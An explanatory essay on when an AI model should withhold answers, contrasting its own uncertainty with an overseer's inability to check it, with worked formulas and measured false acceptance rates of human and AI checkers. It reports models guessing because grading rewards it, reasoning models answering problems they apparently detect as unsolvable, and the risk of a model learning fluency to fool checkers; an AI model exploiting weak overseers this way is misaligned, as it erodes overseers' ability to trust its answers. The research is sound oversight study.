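# When a model should abstain: its own uncertainty and its overseer's inability to check

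## Two reasons for a model to hold back an answer

An AI system abstains when it does not submit an answer for someone to rely on as it stands. The familiar reason to abstain is that the system is unsure it is right. It can also have reason to abstain when it is sure, because the person who must accept or reject the answer may be unable to tell whether the answer is right. The two reasons often occur together, since hard questions tend to be hard for everybody, but a model that is more capable than the people or programs judging its work can be sure of answers they cannot check.

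A case from mathematical physics shows that the two reasons are separate. On 9 September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model finished a 1,147-page proof, written in ordinary mathematical prose, that Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and proving that it "exists" means proving that it is mathematically consistent without simplifying approximations. OpenAI postponed releasing the proof because of the "length and complexity of the work", according to the company statement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a critical post on a Columbia University mathematics blog. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists later assessed the result and said they were satisfied, but wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" the prose proof.

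Suppose that on 9 September the model put the probability of its proof being right at 99%. A model should abstain under the own-uncertainty trigger when its probability of being right is too low, so that trigger does not apply here. It should abstain under the overseer-limit trigger when it estimates that its overseer, the person or weaker AI system that judges the answer, could not tell a right answer from a wrong one. This second trigger does apply, because if five specialists could not claim to understand the prose in full, a version of the same length with one broken step would probably have looked much the same to them.

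In the actual case, people held back the answer. OpenAI waited for a version that a computer could check, and the physicists kept the prose version private for some weeks longer. A model that applied the overseer-limit trigger would have raised the problem itself.

The opposite case, in which the model is unsure but its overseer can check the answer, is better known. An OpenAI model returned "no answer" to the hardest problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better at knowing* reported. Olympiad graders can tell a sound solution from an unsound one, so the model's only reason to abstain was that it could not solve the problem. Both reasons apply when a model has only a shaky guess about a thousand-page problem, and neither applies to a sum that anyone can confirm on a calculator.

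### The overseer, in training and in use

During training, the model learns from a signal the overseer supplies. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) lists labels, reward signals and critiques as the forms this supervision takes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for turning a raw language model into an assistant, people rate the model's answers and training reinforces the highly rated ones. AI systems also do some of the rating, because human labels are expensive. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies AI judges that are weaker than the models whose answers they score.

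When a model is in use, the overseer is whoever accepts or rejects a particular answer, such as a programmer deciding whether to merge some code or a doctor reading a suggested diagnosis. Accepting a wrong answer during use lets one error through, but rewarding one in training makes the model more likely to produce others like it.

Overseers end up weaker than the models they judge mostly because no stronger overseer is available. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly.

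An overseer can lack time as well as knowledge. Bowman and colleagues made college-educated adults into weak overseers by giving them five minutes to answer questions about a story of some 5,000 words, which ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Having too much material to review has the same effect on a whole organisation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) says its authors know of no literature on scaling human oversight to the quantity of code and experiments that AI systems doing AI research would produce.

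For the overseer-limit trigger, a model counts as strong if it is more capable than its overseer on at least some questions, even if the overseer is better on others. A radiologist, for example, may judge a scan better than the model does but be a poor judge of the statistics in the same report.

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, built a laboratory version of this imbalance, known as weak-to-strong training. They train a small model on correct answers and have it label new examples, some of which it gets wrong. They then train a much more capable model on those labels alone. For comparison, they train another copy of the capable model on the correct answers, which gives a ceiling on its performance. The small model stands in for human overseers and the large one for a future system more capable than they are. The large model might just learn to imitate its supervisor, errors included.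 The researchers hope that it already has the relevant knowledge from its earlier training, so that even flawed labels are enough to draw it out. The set-up is useful for studying abstention because the experimenter has the right answers and can see exactly where the overseer goes wrong. However, Burns and colleagues warn that weak models may make different kinds of errors from those people will make when they supervise systems more capable than themselves.

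### Solving is different from checking

An overseer can be much worse than the model at finding answers and still be good at checking them. A hard sudoku may take an hour of trial and error to solve, but checking the finished grid takes only a few minutes, because the checker just has to confirm that the printed clues are intact and that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. So a patient ten-year-old can catch a mistake by a program that solves sudokus in a fraction of a second.

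P versus NP, a famous open question in computer science, is the question of whether problems whose solutions are easy to check are also easy to solve, as Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* explains. Many proposals for overseeing strong models depend on this gap between checking and solving. Burns and colleagues say such methods typically exploit some special structure in the problem, for instance that evaluating an answer is easier than generating one.

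Many answers lack this structure. The classroom "proof" that 1 equals 2 takes a few lines of simple algebra, and every line reads smoothly, including the one that divides by zero. If a similar error appeared in a fluent two-hundred-page argument, a reader could follow every sentence and finish convinced, because following an argument only requires that each step sound reasonable. Checking it requires establishing that each step holds, and a single failed step can leave the conclusion unsupported. While a wrong digit in a sudoku breaks a simple rule somewhere on the grid, a wrong step in a long argument may not be visible.

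Bad writing used to give readers some warning that a mathematical argument might be wrong. The mathematician Terry Tao told Live Science that a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible writer and would emphasise the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal". In his view, AI's arguments look convincing whether they are right or wrong.

Checking an answer also differs from understanding it, because software can now verify a proof without anyone having to follow the argument. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The proof would be far too long in print for any human to check, so Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a small core program verifies each logical step. A day later the non-profit that develops Lean had run the code and expressed "full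 confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

The Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, is a shorter example. OpenAI's system solved it in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the search for the proof took about 88 hours, and translating it into Lean and verifying it took another 17. Two weeks later, mathematicians believed the 166-page manuscript was correct but had learned very little from it. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper "is not written for humans."

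A formal check covers only what the code states, so someone still has to confirm that the code states the right thing. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that in October 2026 a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does capture a solution. Even so, the fact that the code passed the check was not a good reason to trust the paper.

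An answer is therefore checkable only for a given overseer with given time and tools, and only if that overseer would usually accept it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. By this standard, the Yang–Mills result became checkable within two months. In September there was only the prose version. By 10 November the physicists had a Lean version and had confirmed that it matched the problem at hand, so they could test the conclusion without mastering the argument. The model's confidence could have stayed the same throughout. Lean could not settle how significant the theorem is, and *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a later post on the same Columbia blog, rejects the description of it as half of the prize problem.

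Both parts of the definition are needed. If a model is right 99 times in 100, an overseer who accepts all its answers will also be right 99 times in 100, without checking anything. The false acceptance rate, which is the probability that the overseer accepts an answer when it is wrong, reveals this failure. It is 100% for an overseer who accepts everything.

### Forms of abstention, calibration and the competence boundary

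A model can abstain by staying silent or by saying only that it does not know. It can also give the answer with a caveat, such as a note that nobody has verified a proof's central lemma, or hand the case to another person or system.

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, defines abstention more narrowly, as refusing to answer a query, but treats refusal as a spectrum that includes hedged and partial answers. It gives three grounds for abstaining: the query may be ambiguous or unanswerable, the model may lack the knowledge, or an answer may conflict with human values such as safety and privacy. It does not list the overseer's inability to check the answer as a ground.

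Research on learning to defer comes closer. In this setting, a model chooses between acting on a case and passing it to a human or another expert. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) points out that these methods usually model the expert's performance explicitly, so the decision already depends on an estimate of somebody else's ability. But the expert answers the question in the model's place, while an overseer judges the model's answer, and someone may be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other.

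The model does not always decide whether to hold back an answer. *GLiDE* (2026), on a fast decision model trained from slower reasoning models, distinguishes deferral from explicit abstention. In deferral, whoever runs the model sets aside its low-confidence answers after the fact. In explicit abstention, the model itself selects "I don't know", a behaviour it learned in training. An application can combine the two. Weak-to-strong research also uses "abstain" in another sense. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) proposes a system that "abstains" from training on a weak supervisor's labels when the strong model already knows the answer, which does not involve withholding anything from a user.

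The own-uncertainty trigger is usually a simple cut-off on the model's stated confidence, and it works only as well as the model is calibrated on the questions it meets in deployment. A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right, so if it attaches 90% to a thousand answers, about 900 of them are right. This kind of calibration concerns only the model's own answers. A perfectly calibrated model can be 99% sure of a proof and have no estimate of whether its reader would notice if the proof were wrong.

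A model that abstains because its overseer can't check the answer has to estimate the overseer's competence boundary, the line between the answers the overseer can check reliably and those it can't. The model's own confidence is a poor guide to this boundary, because the overseer may have no way to test a step that the model finds easy. The boundary also shifts with circumstances. A specialist with Lean and a free month can check proofs that would be beyond the same specialist with a printout and an afternoon. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with tasks beyond any single expert's competence, and relies largely on complementary labels, with which an expert rules out an answer without having to know the right one. Even within one question, an expert may be able to judge only some of the answers. A cardiologist, for example, might confidently reject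 a heart condition as the diagnosis but be unable to choose among the other candidates.

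## Abstaining because the model is unsure

To abstain when it is unsure, a model needs an estimate of the probability that its answer is right and a cut-off below which it abstains. In the 1950s, the engineer C. K. Chow worked out where to set the cut-off for machines that read printed characters and could reject the ones they were likely to misread. Chow's rule applies unchanged to language models.

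### The cut-off and the cost of a wrong answer

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t points and abstaining earns nothing. If the answer is right with probability p, answering earns on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × t = p(1 + t) − t

Suppose a right answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses t points, and abstaining scores zero. Answering is then better than abstaining only when the probability of being right, p, is greater than t/(1 + t). With t = 3, the cut-off is 0.75. If a model gives four answers that are each 75% likely to be right, it will typically gain three points from three right answers and lose three on the wrong one, for the same total as abstaining. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the cut-off is zero and the model should always guess.

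Abstaining can also carry a penalty, for instance because a person then has to take over the question. If the penalty is 0.2 points and t is still 3, the cut-off falls from 0.75 to 0.70.

Researchers call this set-up selective prediction. They judge it by its coverage, which is the share of questions the model answers, and its error on answered questions, which is the share of those answers that are wrong. A stricter cut-off lowers both. The table shows this for an imaginary, perfectly calibrated model given 1,000 questions. The model is 98% sure of its answer on 400 of them, 92% sure on 200, 80% on 150, 60% on 150 and 30% on the last 100.

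| Penalty t | Answer if p exceeds | Coverage | Wrong answers given | Error on answered questions | Total score if a wrong answer costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 184 | 18.4% | 264 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 90% | 114 | 12.7% | 444 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 75% | 54 | 7.2% | 534 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 60% | 24 | 4.0% | 504 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 40% | 8 | 2.0% | 368 |

Raising the cut-off from 0.75 to 0.90 prevents 30 wrong answers but also withholds 120 right ones. This lowers the total score if each wrong answer loses three points and raises it if each loses nine.

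Under the rule with t = 3, a model that reports 80% confidence on questions it gets right only 60% of the time will still answer them, losing an average of 0.6 points on each. Good calibration isn't enough, though. The imaginary model gets 81.6% of all its answers right, so it would also be calibrated if it reported 81.6% confidence on every question, but it would then answer everything at a cut-off of 0.75 and nothing at 0.90. A model can trade coverage for accuracy only if its confidence tends to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. This is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

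### Where the probability comes from

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a probability for each one. Averaging these probabilities over the answer is the easiest way to estimate the model's confidence. The average requires no labels, but converting it into a probability that the answer is right requires a set of answers that someone has marked. It also measures the likelihood of a particular wording, so a fact that the model could phrase in ten ways may look doubtful. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that models are often well calibrated after their initial training on text, and that later reinforcement learning can make them less so.

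Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy, a refined version, groups the answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. This again needs labels only to set the cut-off, but it multiplies the compute needed for every question. It catches some errors and misses others. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong, which is the kind of disagreement the method detects. When they asked it ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered either 2 or 3 each time, so at least five answers agreed even though all ten were wrong.

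Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence, either before it answers, as the probability that it knows the answer, or afterwards, as the probability that its answer is true. Asking requires no labels, but checking whether the stated probabilities are reliable does. The evidence is mixed. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites one earlier result that such probabilities become better calibrated as models grow, if the prompt is right, and several others that confidence expressed in words performs poorly and generalises badly.

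A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations, rather than its output, to predict, for example, whether its answer will be right. Training a probe requires labelled examples of whatever it is meant to predict. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) compared probes with token probabilities on five open models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. On the smallest model, token probabilities predicted right answers better, with an AUROC of 0.82 against 0.64 for the probe. On the largest, the probe did better, with 0.86 against 0.64 for token probabilities. No single source of confidence was best on every model, though the margins of error are wide because the models answered few questions correctly.

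The method that needs the most labels trains the model itself to predict whether it can answer. Kadavath and colleagues introduced this in 2022 as P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. In the procedure Lang and colleagues describe, the model answers each question, and software labels the question "IK" if the answer matches the correct one and "IDK" if it doesn't. Training on these labels then updates the whole model, including an added output layer that predicts them. In their version, each question comes with a proposed answer for the model to accept or reject. Their 14-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 99.6% when the proposed answer was that cancer results from an unregulated cell cycle, and 13.4% when it was that nitrogen and sulfur oxides dissolve in rain to form "acid snow".

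So every method needs someone who knows some of the right answers, if only to test the scores. A score that passes this test may still be unreliable on questions whose answers nobody can check, a separate problem that matters most for models that are more capable than their overseers.

### Why models guess

Models often answer when their chance of being right is far below any sensible cut-off, partly because they lack the relevant knowledge. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

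That explains why a model lacks the answer, but not why it makes one up instead of saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues blame grading. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, which is Chow's rule with t = 0, so abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure, and developers who train for high scores will end up with a model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer containing made-up facts.

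They propose stating the cut-off and the matching penalty in the question. For a cut-off of c, the penalty is c/(1 − c), which is Chow's formula rearranged. This gives a penalty of 1 for a cut-off of 0.5 and 9 for a cut-off of 0.9. (They list a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but the formula gives 3.) Some school exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have also deducted marks for wrong answers. With an explicit cut-off, graders could also vary it and check whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises.

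The mathematics of this argument is simple and hard to dispute, but the claim that grading made today's models guess is harder to establish. Kirichenko and colleagues have some evidence for it. They tested successive versions of Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention on unanswerable questions mostly improved during the early stages, when the model learned from example answers and human preferences. It then worsened in the last stage, when reinforcement learning rewarded answers that software could verify as correct. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the clear-cut reward is responsible.

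Leading models now differ greatly in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall run by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, measures this with a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and refusals. At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. OpenAI's models have guessed much more. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate at maximum effort had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. The firm removed the easiest questions from the test in October, so the September figures are not strictly comparable with the November ones.

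The test's net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which amounts to a penalty of t = 1. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. It gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions it didn't get right, so it must have got about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 leads by 68 points to about 59 if wrong answers aren't penalized, but Carbon leads by about 45 to 2 if each wrong answer loses three points.

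A low guessing rate alone doesn't make a model useful, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon guessed least but was not among the top three on net score, which means it answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

### Questions with no right answer

The questions in AA-Omniscience all have answers, but users also ask questions that can't be answered because they rest on a false assumption or leave out essential information. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give at the prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Without the weight, a model can't work out the dose, however much it knows about veterinary medicine.

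In principle, Chow's rule tells the model to abstain when no answer could be right, because p is then zero. But the usual estimates of p do not fall to zero on such questions. Wagner sorted questions into those a model answered correctly, those it answered wrongly and those with no answer. Confidence based on token probabilities was clearly higher for correct answers, but nearly the same for wrong answers and answers to unanswerable questions. On the smallest model, it was if anything slightly higher for unanswerable questions than for wrong answers. A single cut-off on this score must therefore screen out both wrong answers and answers to unanswerable questions, and excluding the latter also means rejecting many correct answers.

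Probes spotted unanswerable questions far better than token probabilities did, with AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99 against 0.54 to 0.67. But much of that success was superficial. The unanswerable questions in the test set tended to be philosophical, and a simple classifier given only the words of the question reached 0.87. Wagner therefore repeated the comparison on questions people had asked on Reddit, half of which contained a false assumption. Token probabilities were close to chance, at 0.49 to 0.58, while probes reached 0.69 to 0.73, a real but modest signal.

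Telling the model to point out false assumptions also makes it object to sound questions. With an ordinary prompt, Llama-3.1-8B challenged none of the false assumptions. When Wagner instructed it to point them out, it challenged 74% of them but also objected to 57% of the sound questions, in one case by denying that Neosporin is an antibiotic. When Wagner gave the instruction only for questions that a probe flagged, the model challenged 42% of the false assumptions and objected to 14% of the sound questions.

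Wagner uses two cut-offs instead of one, the first for whether the question has an answer and the second for whether the model's answer is right. The model responds only if both scores are high enough. Wagner allowed the model to respond to at most 15% of unanswerable questions and to give at most 50% of its wrong answers. Within these limits, Llama-3.1-8B could give 12 of its 16 right answers (75%) with two cut-offs, 5 (31%) with one, and 13 with both scores merged into a single number. The experiment supports using both scores more than it supports any particular way of combining them. However, 16 right answers is a small sample, and all five models tested are small by current standards.

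AbstentionBench measures how often larger models abstain on such questions. Kirichenko and colleagues combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with false premises, missing details, or events too recent for the model to know about. They made three of the datasets by deleting necessary information from ordinary maths and science problems. Another language model judged whether each response counted as abstaining and agreed with human annotators 88% of the time.

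The 20 models tested, which date from 2024 and early 2025, almost always abstained on one set of questions whose answers nobody knows, but almost never on a set of medical cases with missing details. Size made almost no difference, even between versions of Llama with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, and the reasoning models often invented the missing information and used it to solve the problem. A system prompt describing when to abstain increased abstention without making the models much more likely to refuse questions they should have answered.

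Some reasoning models apparently detect that a problem has no solution and answer anyway. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five reasoning models maths problems with no solution, such as one that uses an operation without defining it. The prompt explicitly allowed "I don't know", but the abstention rate ranged from 17% for the weakest model to 54% for the strongest. Some responses looped until they reached the length limit. When the researchers interrupted these responses and demanded an answer, the models correctly said "I don't know" at some point on more than half of the problems. Probes could also tell solvable from unsolvable problems, mostly with more than 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning.

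Liu and colleagues used such a probe to detect when a problem looked unsolvable and then nudged the model towards abstaining. The strongest model's abstention rate rose from 54% to 78%, while its accuracy on solvable problems fell from 66.6% to 65.0%. So much of these models' failure to abstain came from not acting on their estimate of whether a problem was solvable, rather than from lacking a good estimate.

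### Trusting the model over its supervisor

A confidence score can also determine which answer a model trains on. In the selective form of weak-to-strong training that Lang and colleagues propose, the strong model trains on its own answer if its P(IK) on a question is above 0.8. Otherwise it trains on the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

The strong model was Qwen-14B, and its supervisor was either GPT-2 or the 1.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen. The measure of success was the share of the performance gap recovered, where 0% means the strong model does no better than its supervisor and 100% means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. With the Qwen supervisor, the selective method recovered 71% of the gap on science questions, compared with 45% for ordinary weak-to-strong training. It recovered 41% compared with 18% on yes-or-no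 reading questions, and 45% compared with 21% on commonsense reading questions. It also beat ordinary training on all three tasks with GPT-2 as supervisor. Its lead over the best rival method was sometimes tiny. On the yes-or-no questions with the Qwen supervisor, its accuracy was 83.39% and the rival's was 83.33%.

The comparison isn't quite even, because the selective method's P(IK) classifier learned from correct answers to a separate set of science exam questions, which the other methods didn't have. Lang and colleagues also ran a version that trained on those same answers without using P(IK) to choose between labels. It recovered 64%, 33% and 30% of the gap, so the extra labels account for some of the improvement and the selection for the rest.

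A bigger concern is that P(IK) transfers unevenly to unfamiliar subjects. After training on the science exam questions, the classifier had an AUROC of 89% on the other science questions, about 80% on the two reading tasks, and 48% on grade-school maths problems, which is slightly worse than chance. Even a classifier trained on those maths problems reached only 69%. To help with tasks beyond human supervision, the method will have to work on hard and unfamiliar questions, where P(IK) did worst.

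The method also ignores how reliable the supervisor is on a given question. If P(IK) is 0.70 and the supervisor has a 55% chance of being right, the method uses the supervisor's label, even though the strong model's own answer would be the better one. If P(IK) is 0.85 and the supervisor is 99% reliable on questions of that kind, the method discards the supervisor's label.

Chow's rule also omits the person who will judge the answer, since it uses only p and t. A developer could set t higher where nobody would catch a mistake, but would first need to know how likely a particular reader is to miss one.

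## Abstaining because the overseer could not check

Two numbers describe how well an overseer can check answers of a given kind. The first, a, is the probability that the overseer accepts a right answer. The second, b, is the false acceptance rate, the probability that the overseer accepts a wrong answer. An answer is checkable when a is high and b is low. If an overseer rejects everything, a and b are both zero. If an overseer tosses a coin, both are one half. Because a equals b in both cases, the verdict carries no information about whether the answer is right.

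Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) use a similar pair of numbers in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* for a person who reviews an argument they could not have produced. They call a review certified if the chance of accepting a false claim is below one limit and the chance of accepting a true claim is above another. This is stricter than a limit on the average, because the limit on false acceptance must hold for every false claim, however the model defends it.

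One of their examples is an organiser who checks a conference schedule for conflicts. Suppose the schedule must meet 100 requirements and breaks one of them. An organiser who checks one requirement at random will miss the conflict 99 times in 100. Here a is 1 and b is 0.99, so a pass is very weak evidence, even though the organiser made no mistake. Further checks would lower b but take more of the organiser's time.

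### What an acceptance is worth as evidence

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 600 are right, so each has a 0.6 chance of being right before anyone checks it. A careful overseer, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, accepts 540 of the right answers and 40 of the 400 wrong ones. Of these 580 accepted answers, 93% are right. A lenient overseer, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.85, also accepts 540 of the right answers but accepts 340 of the wrong ones. Of these 880 accepted answers, only 61% are right, barely more than the 60% before the check.

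The general formula is Bayes' rule, where p is the probability that the answer was right before the check:

P(right, given acceptance) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

An acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is right by a/b, which is 9 for the careful overseer and about 1.06 for the lenient one. The lenient overseer's rejections aren't much use either, since half of the 120 rejected answers are right.

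Even when a check is good, most of the answers it accepts can be wrong if few were right to begin with. *UQ* (2025) gave leading models of the time questions that nobody had yet answered, and screened their answers with an automatic validator. Answers to 144 questions passed. Human reviewers could judge 91 of these and found right answers to only ten. This could happen even if the validator was better than the lenient overseer. If only 2% of a model's answers are right, about 84% of the answers the careful overseer accepts will still be wrong.

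### When to release an answer

The release rule that follows is an illustration and does not come from the literature on abstention. Suppose an accepted answer earns 1 point if it is right and loses t points if it is wrong, while a rejected answer earns nothing. Releasing an answer to the overseer is then worth, on average,

V = pa − t(1 − p)b

When p = 0.6 and t = 5, V with the careful overseer is 0.54 − 5 × 0.04 = +0.34, so the model should release the answer. With the lenient overseer, V is 0.54 − 5 × 0.34 = −1.16, so the model should abstain. Only the false acceptance rate differs between the two cases.

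The cut-off is tb/(a + tb). If a and b are both 1, every answer goes through unchecked and the formula reduces to Chow's rule, whose cut-off is 0.833 when t is 5. The cut-off is 0.36 for the careful overseer and 0.825 for the lenient one, who therefore offers hardly more protection than no overseer.

The rule doesn't count the time the overseer spends checking. If each review took time worth 0.4 points, releasing the answer to the careful overseer would lose slightly more than it gained. The rule also treats rejecting a right answer as harmless, so it overrates overseers who reject a lot.

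### False acceptance rates in practice

The lenient overseer's 0.85 is plausible. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers to problems with known solutions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the more capable Qwen3-32B, so the same checker's false acceptance rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Even if it had accepted every right answer, its approval would have raised a 0.6 probability that an answer was right to 0.82 for the weaker model and only 0.64 for the stronger one.

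The researchers trace this to the kinds of mistakes models make. Weak models often contradict themselves, which a checker can notice without knowing the solution. A stronger model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so the finished answer doesn't contradict itself.

Harder problems instead lowered a, while b showed no clear relationship with difficulty. The checkers tended to work out their own solution and compare it with the given one, so when they got a hard problem wrong, they rejected right answers to it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automated checkers, cites the size of this effect as 49.0% of right answers rejected on the hardest quarter of problems, against 0.6% on the easiest. Hard questions and persuasive wrong answers are therefore separate obstacles to checking.

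Switching to a more capable checker helped little when the answers came from strong models. The models in this experiment are old, but *Hard2Verify* (2025) found a similar pattern among newer ones on difficult mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three checkers it compared in detail, marked the great majority of steps as correct and could not identify stronger models' errors. All three checkers caught Claude Sonnet 4's errors more easily than those of the two stronger models. The gap in capability between model and checker probably matters more than the absolute capability of either.

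Human overseers also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, then had experts review the assessments. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments, which gives a = 0.9 and b = 0.56. What they noticed also had little influence on their own ratings, which they revised about as often when the AI's assessment was wrong (21%) as when it was right (17%). In a release rule, a and b have to describe the overseer's final decision, because a test of what overseers notice may overstate their reliability.

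*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared an AI judge with human labels on customer-service tasks. The judge passed 39.9% of the attempts that people had marked as failures and failed 1.8% of those they had marked as passes. When judging whether an agent had complied with company policy, an overseer who answered "compliant" every time would have scored 0.688 for agreement with the human labels, and none of the study's four evaluators did better.

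The next table applies the illustrative release rule to some of these measurements, again with p = 0.6 and t = 5.

| Overseer | a | b | a − b | Chance right after acceptance | Value of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful overseer (invented) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.93 | +0.34 |
| Lenient overseer (invented) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.61 | −1.16 |
| Experts on teaching videos, *EduPanel* | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.71 | −0.58 |
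| AI judge of service tasks, *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.79 | −0.21 |
| Language model checking maths, Gupta and Joshi | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.79 | −0.17 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a maths reward model, Gupta and Joshi | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.98 | +0.32 |

AceMath-7B-RM rejects almost four in ten right answers, but it is one of only two overseers in the table to which the model should release its answer. Its low false acceptance rate was measured on wrong answers that researchers made by corrupting right ones, and a capable model's real mistakes might be harder to catch.

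The AI judge and AceMath-7B-RM have nearly the same difference between a and b, but an acceptance from AceMath-7B-RM is much stronger evidence that an answer is right. The difference, called Youden's index, is more useful for describing an overseer in training. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analysed a common form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to each question, a checker scores each answer 1 or 0, and training makes the above-average answers more likely. Right answers score a on average and wrong answers score b, so accuracy rises if a − b is positive. If the difference is zero, the model learns nothing from the scores, and if it is negative, wrong answers gradually replace right ones. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the scores on Python programming tasks, the direction of learning changed where the difference was zero, as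 predicted.

According to this theory, a small positive difference slows learning without changing its final result. The AI judge in the table could then be good enough to train on but too lenient to rely on for a single answer, at least when the penalty for a wrong answer is five times the reward for a right one. However, the theory assumes that the checker's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right. An overseer swayed by fluent writing does not fit that assumption, and a model could learn to write fluently instead of correctly.

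### Whose probability?

Every value in the table starts from a 0.6 chance that the answer is right. An overseer might arrive at this figure by knowing how often the model gets such questions right, without knowing how sure it is of this particular answer. The model may be much surer. If it puts the probability at 0.97, and the lenient overseer is as lenient as before, releasing the answer is worth

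0.97 × 0.9 − 5 × 0.03 × 0.85 ≈ +0.75

and the overseer-limit trigger no longer fires. The overseer is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The value has changed sign only because the model expects there to be few wrong answers for the overseer to miss.

The rule's recommendation therefore depends on whose probability is used. The threshold for releasing the answer is 0.825, so the model should abstain if it uses the overseer's 0.6 and release the answer if it uses its own 0.97.

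Whenever a ≥ b > 0, not just for the numbers chosen here, a model that puts its own probability into the release rule will never withhold an answer that Chow's rule would release. Chow's rule releases an answer when p > t(1 − p). Multiplying both sides by b gives pb > t(1 − p)b. Since pa ≥ pb, V must be positive.

Raising the penalty for errors doesn't change this. If a wrong answer loses 50 points instead of 5, releasing the 0.97 answer to the lenient overseer is worth −0.40, so the model should abstain. But the larger penalty also raises Chow's cut-off to 0.98, which is above 0.97, so the own-uncertainty trigger applies too.

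Used this way, the overseer's limits never give the model an additional reason to abstain. A good overseer can only make it reasonable to release answers the model would otherwise have kept back. The overseer-limit trigger can hold back confident answers only if it uses a probability other than the model's own, or if it ignores p and depends only on a and b, for instance by requiring abstention whenever b exceeds some limit. Whether a model that is 97% sure has any good reason to set that figure aside is a separate question.

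### Why learning to defer is not a substitute

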